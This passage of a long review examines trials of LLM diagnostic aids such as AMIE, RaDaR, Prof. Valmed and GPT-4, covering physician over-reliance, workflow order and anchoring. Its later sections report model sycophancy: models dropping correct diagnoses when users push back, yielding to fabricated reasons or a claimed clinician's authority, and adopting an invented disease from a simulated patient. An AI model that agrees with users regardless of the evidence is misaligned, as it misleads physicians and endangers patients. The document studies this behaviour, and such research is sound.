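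A more basic weakness of checking an answer against one's own knowledge is that the physician may not know enough to do it. A physician who knows that a catheter can knock cholesterol loose from an artery wall can test GPT-4's suggestion in seconds against the timing of the pain and the kidney results. One who has never met the condition may dismiss the right diagnosis as far-fetched, which lowers RAIR, or give up a correct first guess because nothing they know contradicts the model's wrong answer, which lowers RSR. A second look with the same knowledge is also not an independent check, because if a gap in that knowledge caused the original mistake, it will probably distort the second look too. A reference work or a further test would be a better check.

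The physicians liked that the chatbot widened the range of conditions they considered, and Kerman and colleagues conclude that it may help physicians in this way. But the unfamiliar conditions that add most to a physician's list are also the hardest to judge using existing knowledge.

Familiarity also affected trust in other interviews. *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI* reports interviews with 20 professionals about a decision tool for patients with several long-term conditions. Eleven said they would feel comfortable trusting the tool if it suggested a familiar course of action in line with usual practice. Others were wary, especially of suggestions that were unfamiliar or outside their expertise. One general practitioner expected to trust the tool highly and not double-check it, since checking would "do away with the value of it". Skipping the check would save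 time, but someone else would then have to catch the tool's errors.

There is some evidence that doctors get better at checking AI answers with experience. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's biomedical informatics department, describes a study in which medical students deferred to incorrect AI advice noticeably more than experienced doctors did on the same diagnostic task. One of the researchers suggests that experts can weigh an explanation against what they already know, while less experienced readers may treat the explanation itself as part of the evidence. Students may also check less often. In a national survey, *Medical Student Experiences With ChatGPT*, many said that they double-checked or edited ChatGPT's responses half the time or less.

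### Looking things up and seeking confirmation

Interviews depend on what people remember and are willing to admit. Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), in *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI*, instead watched 12 clinicians think aloud as they worked through two cases. Both cases concerned treatment rather than diagnosis, mainly the choice of antibiotics for very ill transplant patients. In one, a woman with pneumonia had a transplanted lung, weak kidneys and a severe penicillin allergy, and every possible drug had a drawback.

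Seven of the clinicians could use the chatbot however and whenever they liked. One of them worked out a complete antibiotic plan aloud and only then asked about the dose of vancomycin for a patient with kidney trouble. The chatbot replied with several paragraphs, including reasons and alternative treatments. The clinician scanned the reply, stopped at the dose and dismissed the rest, and described looking only for "the part that tells me if what I'm doing is okay".

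The clinicians used the model to look up facts such as doses, guidelines or reasons to avoid a drug in 86% of encounters (an encounter was one clinician working on one case). They gave it detailed information about the patient in 82% of encounters, but in 70% they only scanned the reply for a keyword, a number or a sign that they were right. These percentages are rough because, with 12 clinicians and two cases, there were at most 24 encounters.

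A clinician can give the model every detail of a case, ask it one narrow question and read one line of the answer. Siden and colleagues' scheme would class that person as a copy-paster, together with someone who asked for a full differential and worked through it. Grouping such different uses together may explain why pasting the whole vignette brought no visible advantage in the trials.

Several clinicians deliberately restricted the model, though they knew it could do more. One asked it only narrow questions because it otherwise produced too much text, and another did not want it to lead the reasoning unasked. Rahdari and colleagues regard this as a rational way to work under time pressure. However, a clinician with a wrong plan may then never read output that would have contradicted it.

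Some participants worked differently. On a questionnaire about decision styles, some scored as maximisers, who look for the best possible option and find it hard to commit, and the rest as satisficers, who settle for one that is good enough. Rahdari and colleagues report that the maximisers mostly wanted confirmation of a decision they had already thought through, while the satisficers more often asked the model to compare options. The study had a dozen participants, which is too few to establish this difference.

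Rahdari and colleagues changed the procedure for the other five clinicians. During part of the first case, they had to write a note to a specialist, summarising the patient and stating their question, and then use the note as their prompt. The task was familiar from hospital work, and it presented the model as a consultant instead of a reference book. The clinicians now read the replies more critically, checking whether the model had identified the main problem and the constraints in their note. One objected that it had listed assessing the patient's circulation as a step when it should have recommended giving oxygen. Another read the top three recommendations first, then one section for the details.

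The change is encouraging but hard to interpret. Different people took part in the two phases, and the second group's prompts were longer as well as more formal. Rahdari and colleagues did not score anyone's decisions, so it is unclear whether the closer reading led to better treatment. A note to a specialist is also a summary, and in the cholesterol case it could leave out the angioplasty just as the invented summary did. Sending the full case with the note would avoid that, and one participant expected it to get a better response.

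The clinicians had firm views on how the model should present its reasons. They found hedged rankings and percentages of little use, and one did not know what to do with a confidence of 63%. When Rahdari and colleagues showed them mock-ups of other displays, they preferred diagrams that let them trace why some options were ruled out and another was kept. They had only looked at these designs and had not used them to make a decision.

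### What makes a model's reasoning convincing

If physicians filter the answers they get from LLMs, it matters which features lead them to accept an answer. In *Do I Trust the AI?*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 37 physicians judge complete analyses of nine cases. For each case, six LLMs and three physicians had each questioned a simulated patient, asked for test results, and given a diagnosis and a treatment plan. The judges rated every analysis on seven scales and ranked the nine analyses of each case from best to worst.

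Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 most often took the top places, slightly ahead of senior specialists, while physicians from other specialties usually came last. Xu and colleagues estimated how much each rating contributed to the ranking. Clinical acceptability, a broad rating of whether one could safely act on the analysis in practice, had the largest weight, at 0.58. The logic of the questions put to the patient came next at 0.44, followed by the accuracy of the diagnosis at 0.36.

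This is a little surprising, because physicians Xu and colleagues interviewed beforehand had said that a correct diagnosis mattered most. The difference between 0.44 and 0.36 is within the margin of error, and the ratings overlap, so the order is uncertain. Still, physicians do seem to give real weight to how an analyst arrived at an answer, even when they can see whether the answer is correct.

They could see this because the interface displayed a reference answer beside each analysis, but some of them still distrusted correct conclusions. One judge complained that a model had suggested tuberculosis without asking for the relevant tests, which left the diagnosis unverified. In a rare neurological case that most of the analysts failed to diagnose, Gemini 2.5 Pro named the right disease, but its reasoning was incoherent and did not support the diagnosis. In practice, a physician without the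 reference answer would have had good reason to reject this correct diagnosis.

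## Trials on difficult and rare diseases

In the Google study, McDuff and colleagues loaded the text of the case into the chat window for the physicians. Leaving out important findings therefore cannot explain why these physicians also scored below the model.

In the final version of the study, published in *Nature* in 2025, the model is named AMIE. The study used 302 cases from a *New England Journal of Medicine* series in which an expert reasons through a puzzling case before the confirmed diagnosis is revealed. The researchers grouped 20 internists into ten pairs with similar experience and gave each pair a share of the cases. Both members of a pair read every case in their share and first listed three to ten diagnoses unaided. They then revised their lists. For each case, one member was randomly assigned to use AMIE, while the other had only search engines and other conventional resources.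 Specialists who had read the full report, including the diagnosis, graded the lists without knowing who or what had produced them.

### Better with the model, but below it

Top-10 accuracy was 36.1% for physicians without assistance, 44.4% with search, 51.7% with AMIE and 59.1% for AMIE alone. The 36.1% is for the physicians who went on to use search, but those who went on to use AMIE started at about 31%. The table gives the number of lists that included the right diagnosis, with the totals calculated from the published percentages.

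| | Search | AMIE |
|---|---|---|
| Before assistance | 109 (36%) | 94 (31%) |
| Right diagnosis added | 37 | 73 |
| Right diagnosis dropped | 12 | 11 |
| After assistance | 134 (44%) | 156 (52%) |

AMIE raised top-10 accuracy by about 21 percentage points, and search raised it by 8. Physicians rarely dropped a correct diagnosis after consulting the model, and they added a correct one they had missed nearly seven times as often.

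The physicians still fell short of AMIE because they did not use all of its correct suggestions. AMIE's own lists included the right diagnosis in 177 cases, and the physicians' first lists included it in 94, so AMIE listed the right diagnosis in at least 83 cases where the physician's first list had missed it. The physicians added it in only 73 cases, which leaves at least ten missed opportunities. The true number is probably well above ten, since AMIE is unlikely to have got all 94 of the physicians' cases right. The physicians also ended up with the right diagnosis in some cases where AMIE had missed it, but the reverse happened in 21 more cases. The count of missed opportunities is slightly uncertain because AMIE's replies in the chat may have differed from the lists that the specialists graded.

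McDuff and colleagues interviewed five of the physicians and suggest that they discarded any output from AMIE that they thought wrong or irrelevant. The physicians tended to stay close to their first lists, and having to write those down beforehand may have strengthened this tendency. Several had noticed that their follow-up questions could lead AMIE towards conclusions that the evidence did not support. They also wanted it to indicate when it was unsure.

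Filtering is useful if it removes bad suggestions. Top-10 accuracy does not measure this, because it does not penalize a list for irrelevant diagnoses. The specialists also rated how appropriate each list was as a whole, on a scale from 1 to 5. AMIE's lists averaged 4.34 and the assisted physicians' lists averaged 4.06, so the filtering does not seem to have improved the lists. The physicians had room to include more suggestions, since their final lists averaged 7.6 entries out of a possible ten. Some of their rejections may still have been reasonable, because they could see the scans and tables of laboratory results, while AMIE had only the main text.

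Compared with search, AMIE helped physicians include the right diagnosis on their lists much more than it helped them rank it first. Physicians ranked it first in 24.3% of cases with search and 25.2% with AMIE, while AMIE alone did so in 29.2%. The small gain in first-place rankings fits the suggestion from the GPT-4 trials that physicians add a chatbot's ideas to their own more readily than they replace a diagnosis they already favour. One participant said that AMIE was most helpful in simpler cases with a telltale sign, and that in complex cases it tended to draw conclusions from isolated symptoms.

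The cases were published, so some of them may have been in AMIE's training data. In their preprint, McDuff and colleagues report that some older cases shared passages with the training data, but none from 2022 onwards did. On the cases without overlap, AMIE's lists included the right diagnosis 55% of the time and the assisted physicians' lists 52%, which would nearly close the gap between them. But AMIE's lead in ranking the right diagnosis first was larger on these cases than on the full set, at 35% to 25%. There were only about 60 cases without overlap, so neither result is strong evidence. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the study and employed all its authors.

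### A model trained for rare diseases

Physicians have less knowledge with which to judge an LLM's suggestions when they may never have seen the disease. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested RaDaR as an aid to physicians in *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*. RaDaR is an LLM trained for rare diseases and small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers.

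The researchers trained RaDaR on about 49,000 cases from published reports and 105,000 that another LLM invented using databases of rare diseases. For each case, a larger model, DeepSeek-R1, wrote step-by-step reasoning for RaDaR to imitate. When DeepSeek-R1 got a case wrong, the researchers told it the right diagnosis, had it reason again, and added the corrected reasoning to the training set. RaDaR therefore learned partly from reasons written by a model that already had the answer. This can be a good way to teach diagnosis, but it does not ensure that the reasons RaDaR writes reflect how it reached its diagnosis.

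For the trial, Chen and colleagues recruited 84 physicians from 28 hospitals in January 2026. The physicians worked in internal medicine, neurology or paediatrics, and half had practised for four years or less. Each physician diagnosed five cases in their own field from the records of Peking Union Medical College Hospital, first unaided and then with help. The control group could search the internet but not use an LLM, and the other group could use both the internet and RaDaR.

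Unaided, physicians in the control group diagnosed 11.5% of cases correctly, and those in the RaDaR group 13.3%. Internet search raised the control group's accuracy to 28.0%, while the RaDaR group reached 49.4%, a difference of 21 percentage points (95% interval 11 to 32). Both groups took just under four minutes per case.

This is the clearest benefit in any of the trials so far, though the scoring was fairly generous because graders accepted closely related diagnoses as well as exact ones. The paper also describes the outcome in two ways, once as giving the correct final diagnosis and once as including it in a list, which is easier. Only 76 physicians finished, 40 in the control group and 36 with RaDaR. If the groups started out equal, as the design intended, six physicians left the RaDaR group and two left the control group, which is too few to explain a gap this large.

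The choice of control group also limits the result. Specialists in rare diseases already have software such as Exomiser, which can match a coded list of a patient's signs against disease databases. *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy* (Reese et al., 2026) compared Exomiser with seven LLMs on 5,213 published cases. Exomiser ranked the right diagnosis first in 35.5% of cases, and the best LLM did so in 23.6%. Chen and colleagues found that RaDaR did better than Exomiser on the same cases when each could list five diseases. But they did not give the control physicians software like Exomiser, so the trial shows only that RaDaR is more useful than a web search.

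They also give no score for RaDaR alone on the 50 trial cases. The nearest figure comes from 211 records from the same hospital, for which RaDaR's list of five diagnoses included the right one 67% of the time. If the trial cases were about as difficult, the assisted physicians again did worse than the model. This is only a guess, because graders judged the physicians' answers by a different standard than RaDaR's lists.

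Chen and colleagues asked the physicians after each case how confident they were. Physicians using RaDaR had high or very high confidence in 65.9% of their wrong diagnoses, compared with 27.1% in the control group. RaDaR users made fewer mistakes overall, but about 33% of all their answers were both wrong and confident, compared with about 20% in the control group. A physician who is confident in a wrong diagnosis has less reason to order another test or refer the patient. The trial did not compare RaDaR's diagnoses with and without its reasoning, so the added confidence may come from the reasoning, the list of diagnoses or simply the use of a specialised system.

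Every patient in the trial had a rare disease. Nearly all patients in an ordinary clinic have something more common, so a tool that readily suggests rare diseases could lead to many unnecessary tests there. In a second study in the paper, the researchers gave RaDaR the records of 113 patients one visit at a time. In 61% of cases, it listed the eventual diagnosis before the physicians had recorded any suspicion of it. All 113 patients also turned out to have a rare disease, so the study cannot show how often RaDaR would have raised a false alarm.

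### A certified system in rheumatology

The rheumatology trial ALLIANCE had a less favourable result. It tested Prof. Valmed, an LLM system that received the European Union's CE mark in March 2025, which allows its sale for medical use. The trial's registry entry, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Evaluation of a Retrieval Augmented Large Language Model as a Diagnostic Copilot*, describes the system as retrieval-augmented, meaning that it looks up documents to use in its answers.

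According to MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026), Johannes Knitza of the University of Marburg and colleagues recruited 82 physicians in Germany and Norway, about a quarter of them rheumatologists. Half used Prof. Valmed and half used their usual resources. All worked on the same three published cases and could list up to three diagnoses for each. The cases were Cogan syndrome, which inflames the eyes and inner ears; dermatomyositis, which affects skin and muscle; and familial Mediterranean fever, an inherited cause of repeated fevers.

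The first diagnosis was right in 33.3% of cases with Prof. Valmed and 35.0% without it, a difference of about two answers. The right disease was among the three diagnoses in 49.2% of cases with Prof. Valmed and 39.2% without it, but chance could easily explain that gap. Physicians using Prof. Valmed were clearly faster, averaging 94 seconds per case compared with 206 for the control group.

Prof. Valmed alone ranked the right diagnosis first in 33.3% of cases and included it among three diagnoses in 47.6%. It was no better than the control group at naming the disease, so physicians who followed it had little to gain. The studies differ too much in cases and scoring for a strict comparison, but the results are easier to understand side by side.

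| Trial and measure | Usual resources | With the LLM | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMIE, right diagnosis among ten | 44% | 52% | 59% |
| RaDaR, right diagnosis | 28% | 49% | Not reported |
| Prof. Valmed, first diagnosis | 35% | 33% | 33% |
| Prof. Valmed, right diagnosis among three | 39% | 49% | 48% |

Physicians scored higher with a model's help only in the trials where the model alone did better than physicians with their usual resources. Whether a model is certified or specialised matters less here than how it compares with what physicians already have.

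Physicians using Prof. Valmed scored almost the same as the system itself, as would be expected if most of them accepted its answers. The investigators' exploratory analysis supports this interpretation. They found substantial over-reliance, while physicians seldom ignored good advice. Average confidence in the assisted group rose from 39% to 57%, while accuracy rose from 22% to 33%. Confidence also exceeded accuracy in the control group. The trial used only three cases, so a single case that Prof. Valmed got wrong could account for much of the over-reliance, and the finding needs to be tested on more cases.

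Saving time is useful if accuracy stays the same, but physicians may save time by checking less. The AMIE and RaDaR trials found no time savings. In the AMIE trial, physicians took about seven minutes to revise a list of possible diagnoses whether they used AMIE or search.

### When differences in experience disappear

Physicians who know least about a disease should gain most from a list of possible diagnoses. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect in 28 physicians at a large hospital in Chengdu, China. Seven physicians came from each of four levels: recent residency graduates, attending physicians from other specialties, attending haematologists (specialists in blood diseases) and consultant haematologists.

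Each physician diagnosed five cases of rare blood disease in three steps. They first answered from the admission record alone. They then saw ten diagnoses from ChatGPT-o1 and answered again. Finally, they read the model's analysis and its chain-of-thought explanation and gave a third answer. The researchers scored every answer from 1 to 5 by how close it was to the correct diagnosis.

At the first step, both groups of haematologists scored significantly higher than both groups of non-specialists. After the list appeared, there were no significant differences between the four groups. Only the non-specialists had improved; the haematologists' scores were already high at the first step.

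With seven physicians at each level, a moderate gap between the groups could easily go undetected, so the lack of a significant difference does not show that they had become equal. The evidence that non-specialists improved is stronger than the evidence that the gap disappeared.

The results also do not show that the non-specialists learned more, because they answered the same case again with the model's list in front of them. To measure learning, the researchers would have had to test them later on new patients, without the model. Even then, any improvement might have come from seeing the true diagnosis after each case rather than from using the model.

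The simpler interpretation is that everyone was choosing from the same ten diagnoses. Suppose a record describes nerve damage, an enlarged liver and thickened skin. A haematologist may think of POEMS syndrome, a rare disorder that combines these signs with an abnormal blood protein. A recently qualified physician may not recall that the syndrome exists, but can see that it fits once the name is on the screen. This helps the patient, but the physician may be no more likely to think of POEMS syndrome next time.

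The effect of the written reasons supports this interpretation. If the non-specialists had needed the reasons to understand why a diagnosis fitted, their scores should have risen again at the third step. The average rose slightly, but not significantly. Most of the benefit came from the names alone. This is one of the few studies to show physicians the list before the reasons, so it gives direct evidence of what the reasons add. That order may have reduced the reasons' effect, though, because the physicians had already committed to two answers before reading any of them.

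On some cases the list did not include the right diagnosis. Yu and colleagues call these outputs biased and conclude that they often mislead physicians. The odds that a physician's answer failed to improve were about 46 times higher on these cases, with an interval from 6 to nearly 5,900. Reading the reasons made no clear difference, so the reasons did not make up for a wrong list. However, failing to improve is different from being misled, since a list without the right diagnosis can hardly help anyone find it. The result also counts physicians who gave the same wrong answer before and after seeing the list. Measuring harm would require the number of physicians who gave up a right answer. An experiment with radiologists tests more directly whether expertise protects a reader from a wrong rationale.

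Other trials give limited support to the idea that assistance narrows gaps in experience. Chen and colleagues found no sign that RaDaR helped physicians with up to five years of practice more than those with longer careers. This is compatible with the Chengdu result, because the haematologists there had specialist knowledge that the other physicians lacked, whereas a paediatrician with 20 years' experience may know as little about a particular rare disease as a new colleague. The GPT-4 diagnosis trial was too small to show whether residents gained more than attending physicians.

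Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Enhance Diagnostic Reasoning of Medical Students in Rheumatology*, report that students with an LLM were more accurate than both students with conventional resources and the LLM alone. Copying the LLM's answers could at best have matched its accuracy, so these beginners must have contributed something of their own. They spent an average of 505 seconds per case, compared with 287 in the control group. In ALLIANCE, another trial Knitza co-authored, physicians using Prof. Valmed took 94 seconds and did no better than the system. The contrast suggests that people add more when they work through the output at length, but the two trials had different participants, systems and cases.

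Yu and colleagues compared only scores. To measure how far physicians converge, researchers would need to compare the diseases the physicians name, including on cases where the model is wrong. This matters because hospitals rely on second opinions. If two physicians each get 30% of cases wrong and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong on only 9%. If both take their answers from the same list, both could be wrong on the full 30%, and their agreement would wrongly suggest that the diagnosis was correct.

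Two physicians who consult the same model about the same patient might not see the same list of diagnoses. When Yu and colleagues gave each of seven models the same record five times, the lists often changed. ChatGPT-4o was the least consistent, with an overlap between lists of 0.15 on a scale where 1 means identical. This variation would make colleagues less likely to share every mistake, but whether physicians see the right diagnosis can then depend on which run they get.

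## A trial of who should give the first opinion, physician or model

In the AMIE and RaDaR trials, every physician had to write down an answer before seeing the model's. This order lets physicians form their own judgement, but may make them reluctant to change it. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) compared this order with the reverse in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. Several of them had worked on the 2024 trial of GPT-4 for diagnosis, and they reused its six vignettes and 19-point grid.

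The researchers recruited 70 physicians (39 residents and 31 attending physicians) between December 2024 and January 2025. Almost all worked in internal medicine. The physicians joined one-hour online sessions in groups of up to five, and the researchers randomised whole sessions instead of individuals. 43 physicians gave their opinion first and completed 146 cases, while 27 saw the model's opinion first and completed 108.

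The model was GPT-4 with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions for every conversation. These required it to rank five possible diagnoses and suggest seven next steps, although the grid had room for only three of each. It then had to merge its analysis with the physician's in a table showing where the two agreed and disagreed. Each row gave a diagnosis, who had proposed it (the physician, the model or both), and a short critique with the findings for and against.

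### The two workflows

In the physician-first workflow, the physician read the vignette, consulted conventional resources and filled in the whole grid. The physician then pasted the vignette and the completed answers into the chat. The model gave its own analysis, followed by the table. After any further discussion with the model, the physician revised or kept the original answers. The researchers scored both versions.

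In the model-first workflow, the physician pasted only the vignette into the model, read its diagnoses and next steps, and filled in the grid while they were on the screen. The table was optional. This workflow leaves no record of what the physician would have answered alone.

A facilitator demonstrated the pasting at the start of each session and stayed to help. She also reminded participants that the model could be wrong.

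### The scores

| Group | Cases scored | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional resources | 146 | 75% |
| Physician first | 146 | 82% |
| Model first | 108 | 85% |
| Model alone | 30 | 87% |

Physicians who saw the model's opinion first scored 9.9 percentage points higher than physicians with conventional resources (95% interval 4.7 to 15), or almost two points on the grid. Physicians who gave their own opinion first gained 6.8 percentage points (4.0 to 9.6). The result was inconclusive on the trial's main question, which order works better. The model-first group scored 3.0 percentage points higher than the physician-first group (−1.7 to 7.6), and the researchers had planned the trial to detect a difference of 10.

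The paper gives three accuracy figures for the model alone: 90% in the abstract, an average of 87% in the results section, and a median of 89.5% (17 points out of 19) in the discussion. The abstract's figure is probably the median rounded up. The physicians' scores, 85% in the model-first group and 82% in the physician-first group, are means, so the fair comparison is with the model's 87%. The model then leads by 2 and 5 points, instead of the 5 and 8 calculated from the abstract's figure. Everett and colleagues found no significant difference between the model alone and the assisted physicians.

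The 30 model-alone answers were a random sample, five per vignette, of what the model had written for physicians in the model-first group. In the 2024 trial, the model's score came from a prompt written by the researchers, while physicians had to write their own prompts. In this trial, graders scored the same kind of output that physicians had read, and physicians who read it scored nearly as high as the model. The comparison may slightly understate the model's performance, because graders counted only its first three next steps and the prompt had not asked it to put them in order. The trial shows augmentation but provides no evidence of synergy.

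### Which answers improved

The final diagnosis and the next steps are worth 4 of the 19 points. In the physician-first group, the score on these parts rose in 52 cases (36%) after the physician saw the model's analysis, and fell in 12 (8%). Everett and colleagues report 83 unchanged cases, which brings the total to 147, one more than the trial had.

The 36% is a share of all cases, including 61 in which physicians already had all four points and could not improve. Among the other 85, about three in five improved. In 13 cases the score rose by three or four points. Next steps are worth only two, so the physician must have changed to a better final diagnosis in each of these cases. Physicians will therefore sometimes abandon a diagnosis even after writing it down, which the 2024 trial had left in doubt. The published scores cannot be used to calculate how often they do so when they should,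 or to calculate RAIR or RSR, because they combine diagnoses with next steps.

Of the 12 cases that got worse, 11 lost a single point, which could mean a vaguer diagnosis or a poorer choice of test. Everett and colleagues point out that nobody yet knows how often such losses would harm a patient. Participants probably did not notice the losses, since at least 96% in each group agreed that the model's recommendations had increased their confidence in their differential.

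On the same four points, the model-first group scored 8.9 percentage points higher than the physician-first group (1.1 to 16), or about a third of one of the four points. The researchers' test treated every case as independent, although each physician contributed several, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

### When physicians anchor on the model

Everett and colleagues suspect that a model's diagnoses are more persuasive when physicians see them before forming their own. They cite a radiology experiment, *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and Lungren, 2022), which compared showing AI findings at the start of a reading with showing them after the radiologist had made a provisional decision.

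Earlier research suggests that each order has a drawback. According to the summary in *From Evidence to Decision* (2024), people who see the AI's answer first decide faster and feel more confident, but rely on it too much. Deciding first makes them less likely to accept wrong advice, but experts who do so also make less use of good advice. Going first should therefore raise a physician's RSR and lower their RAIR. The better order then depends on how often the model is right when the physician is wrong.

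Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, later gave the trial's six vignettes to GPT-4o, using the trial's system prompt. Without a physician's answers, the model's list included the correct diagnosis in every run on five vignettes and in 90% of runs on the sixth. Physicians who simply followed such a model would seldom go wrong, so the trial could hardly have detected harm from anchoring on it. The model-first group's small lead may not hold on cases where the model makes more mistakes.

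### When the model anchors on the physician

The facilitator noticed that the model's supposedly independent analysis often resembled what the physician had just entered. The system prompt instructed the model to analyse the case before considering the physician's answers. But an LLM generates its reply from everything in the conversation, and in this workflow the answers were in the same message as the vignette, so they could still influence the analysis despite the instruction.

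Everett and colleagues checked this on a random sample of 29 cases from each group, all from two of the vignettes. All three of the physician's diagnoses appeared in the model's list in 48% of cases when the physician had gone first, compared with 3% when the model had. For next steps, overlap was complete in 52% of physician-first cases and 24% of model-first cases.

The researchers got the 3% by comparing the model's lists from the model-first group with answers that physicians in the other group had written. Those physicians never saw the lists, so the 3% estimates how often a physician and the model would name the same diseases by coincidence. It does not measure how often physicians rejected what the model told them. The difference is about 14 cases against one. The sample is small and the researchers chose this analysis after reading transcripts, but chance is unlikely to explain such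 a gap.

Overlap alone still does not prove that the physician influenced the model's judgement. The model listed five diagnoses, so it could include all three of the physician's and still have room for the right one. It might also have included the physician's candidates to discuss them, without ranking them highly. Some influence is reasonable, since a competent physician's suspicion is evidence about the patient. To find out whether the influence did harm, one has to check whether the model drops a correct diagnosis it would otherwise have listed.

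Lopez and colleagues did this with 92 of the answers physicians wrote in the trial. They ran GPT-4o 20 times on each vignette alone and 20 times with a physician's answers added. In 25 of the 92, the physician missed the correct diagnosis and the tests needed to reach it. The table shows how often the model's list included the correct diagnosis in those cases.

| Vignette | Physicians who missed the diagnosis | Model sees only the vignette | Model also sees the physician's answers |
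|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 8 | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 4 | 100% | 78% |
| 5 | 2 | 100% | 100% |
| 6 | 9 | 90% | 2% |

Over all 25, the share of lists with the correct diagnosis fell from 96% to 61%. Nearly all of the drop came from one vignette, so the average is a poor guide to what would happen on a new case. On the second vignette, eight physicians' wrong answers had no effect. On the sixth, a physician who had missed the disease would almost never have found it in the second opinion.

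A second opinion from the model helps most when the physician is wrong and the model would be right on its own. If the model instead repeats the physician's mistake, even a physician who accepts every good suggestion gains nothing. The repeated mistake also looks like confirmation, especially when a heading describes the model's analysis as independent.

The physician can avoid this and still give the first opinion by writing down an answer, pasting only the vignette into the model, and then comparing the two lists. A few participants in the physician-first group did paste in the vignette without their answers, against instructions. If a model readily conforms, Lopez and colleagues recommend getting its list before entering one's own reasoning.

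### Agreement that carries no information

Researchers call a model sycophantic if it tends to agree with users or please them whether or not they are right. Everett and colleagues trace the tendency to a common training method in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer, which may be answers that agree with them. Lopez and colleagues distinguish sycophancy from what happened to the lists, where the model included the physician's diagnoses in its own analysis without marking where they came from. When a model tells a physician "you're right", the physician can at least see that it is agreeing.

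In one exchange in the trial, the system told a physician in the model-first group that the patient had a fever. The physician objected that the vignette reported no fever, and the system openly agreed. It called the objection "absolutely correct" and explained that the patient felt febrile but had a temperature of 99.6 °F (37.6 °C), below the usual threshold of 100.4 °F. The physician had caught a factual error by checking the text. The system's agreement added little, because the exchange doesn't show whether it would have agreed as readily with a wrong objection.

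Lopez and colleagues tested this on 61 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Once a model had chosen a diagnosis, they argued for a different one. GPT-4o accepted the correct diagnosis in 100% of runs where it started out wrong, but it also switched to a plausible alternative in 97% of runs where it started out right, so a physician could learn almost nothing from its agreement. GPT-5 with its reasoning setting turned up gave up a correct diagnosis only 6% to 7% of the time, but it accepted a valid correction only about 27% of the time. These rates are the model's counterparts to the physician's RSR and RAIR, and most models that did well on one did badly on the other.

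Newer models are less likely to abandon their own diagnoses when given a physician's list that omits the right answer. In the same cases, such a list lowered GPT-4o's success rate by 30 percentage points, the largest drop among 21 model configurations. The average drop was about 5 points, and Gemini 3 Pro's was essentially zero. A list that included the right answer raised the models' success rate by 20 points on average, though some of that gain came from copying. Lopez and colleagues tried adding a sentence in which the physician admitted to being unsure with three of the models, and it mostly removed the harm and kept the benefit.

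The speaker's status also affects a model's accuracy. In *ROUNDS*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the same wrong diagnosis after a complete case, attributing it either to experienced clinicians or to neighbours without medical training. Every model was less accurate when the diagnosis came from clinicians than when it came from neighbours, by 5 to 38 percentage points. The wording also differed in other ways, but a gap of 7 points remained when they changed only the description of the source for one model, GPT-5-mini. Deferring to clinicians over neighbours is sensible in general, but here the models already had all the findings and the clinicians added none.

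A model can be influenced more by reasons than by the seniority of the person giving the answer. In *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (Zhu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o corrected 58% of its errors when a medical student gave the right answer with valid reasons, but only 36% when a specialist gave the answer alone. Giving weight to reasons is desirable, but when the researchers fabricated plausible reasons for a wrong answer, about 30% of correct decisions became errors. The models were responding to how convincing the reasons were and did not reliably distinguish sound reasons from unsound ones. In an example from *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026), a simulated patient's belief in an invented "Vorliera syndrome" led the model to replace its correct leading diagnosis with that disease within one turn.

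A model can anchor on what it reads first even when there is no user opinion to agree with. *CLIMB* (2026) presented models with patients who had two equally severe diseases. GPT-5.6 identified the disease whose findings came first about twice as often as the other. Training a model to be less agreeable may therefore not eliminate anchoring, since a physician's summary also determines what the model reads first.

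### Whether the workflow caused the gain

Physicians gained 7 to 10 points in this trial, compared with 2 in the 2024 trial on the same vignettes. In the journal article, Everett and colleagues attribute the gains to tailoring the model for collaboration rather than to a better underlying model, noting that GPT-4 alone scored about the same in both trials. They wrote more cautiously of "potential gains" from tailoring in their 2025 preprint, *From Tool to Teammate*. The journal article still describes the study as exploratory and its results as hypotheses for later trials.

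The trial had no group using ordinary ChatGPT, so the claim rests on a comparison between two trials held a year apart. Only 8% of the later participants had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in 2024. The later participants also had a facilitator and a demonstration, which ensured that nearly everyone entered the full case. Entering the full case probably explains little by itself, because Siden and colleagues found no higher scores among the 2024 physicians who had pasted in whole vignettes. Experience with chatbots may matter more, although the 2024 data on frequent users were too sparse to show it.

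Another weakness is that the trial had no separate control group. The conventional baseline of 75% comes from the physician-first group's answers before they opened the chat, so their 7-point gain compares the same people's first and second attempts at the same case. A second attempt lets physicians fill empty boxes and correct mistakes, which earns points on this grid with or without a model. Physicians who know they can revise may also put less effort into the first attempt. That does not seem to have happened on a large scale, because the baseline is close to the 2024 control group's median of 74%.

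The model-first group is better evidence that access to the system helped. Its physicians answered each case only once, so a second attempt cannot explain their gain of almost 10 points, and the researchers had assigned sessions to the two workflows at random. But this comparison shows only that physicians did better with the system as a whole than with conventional resources. The same physicians might also have done better with an ordinary chatbot. A rough calculation from the published intervals suggests that this gain was 8 points larger than the one in 2024, with an interval from about 0 to 16.

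It is also unclear which part of the package mattered. Its most distinctive feature was the table of agreements, disagreements and critiques. The physician-first workflow displayed this table automatically, except in the 10% of cases where the model left it out. In the model-first workflow it was optional, yet those physicians scored at least as well. They may have benefited mainly from a ranked list of five diagnoses, much as the non-specialists in Chengdu improved when they saw the names and hardly at all when they read the reasons. Testing the critique would require giving one group the list alone and another the list with the critique. A third group with plain GPT-4 would show whether the tailoring mattered at all.

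## Two trials in Pakistan: access for trained physicians, and planted errors

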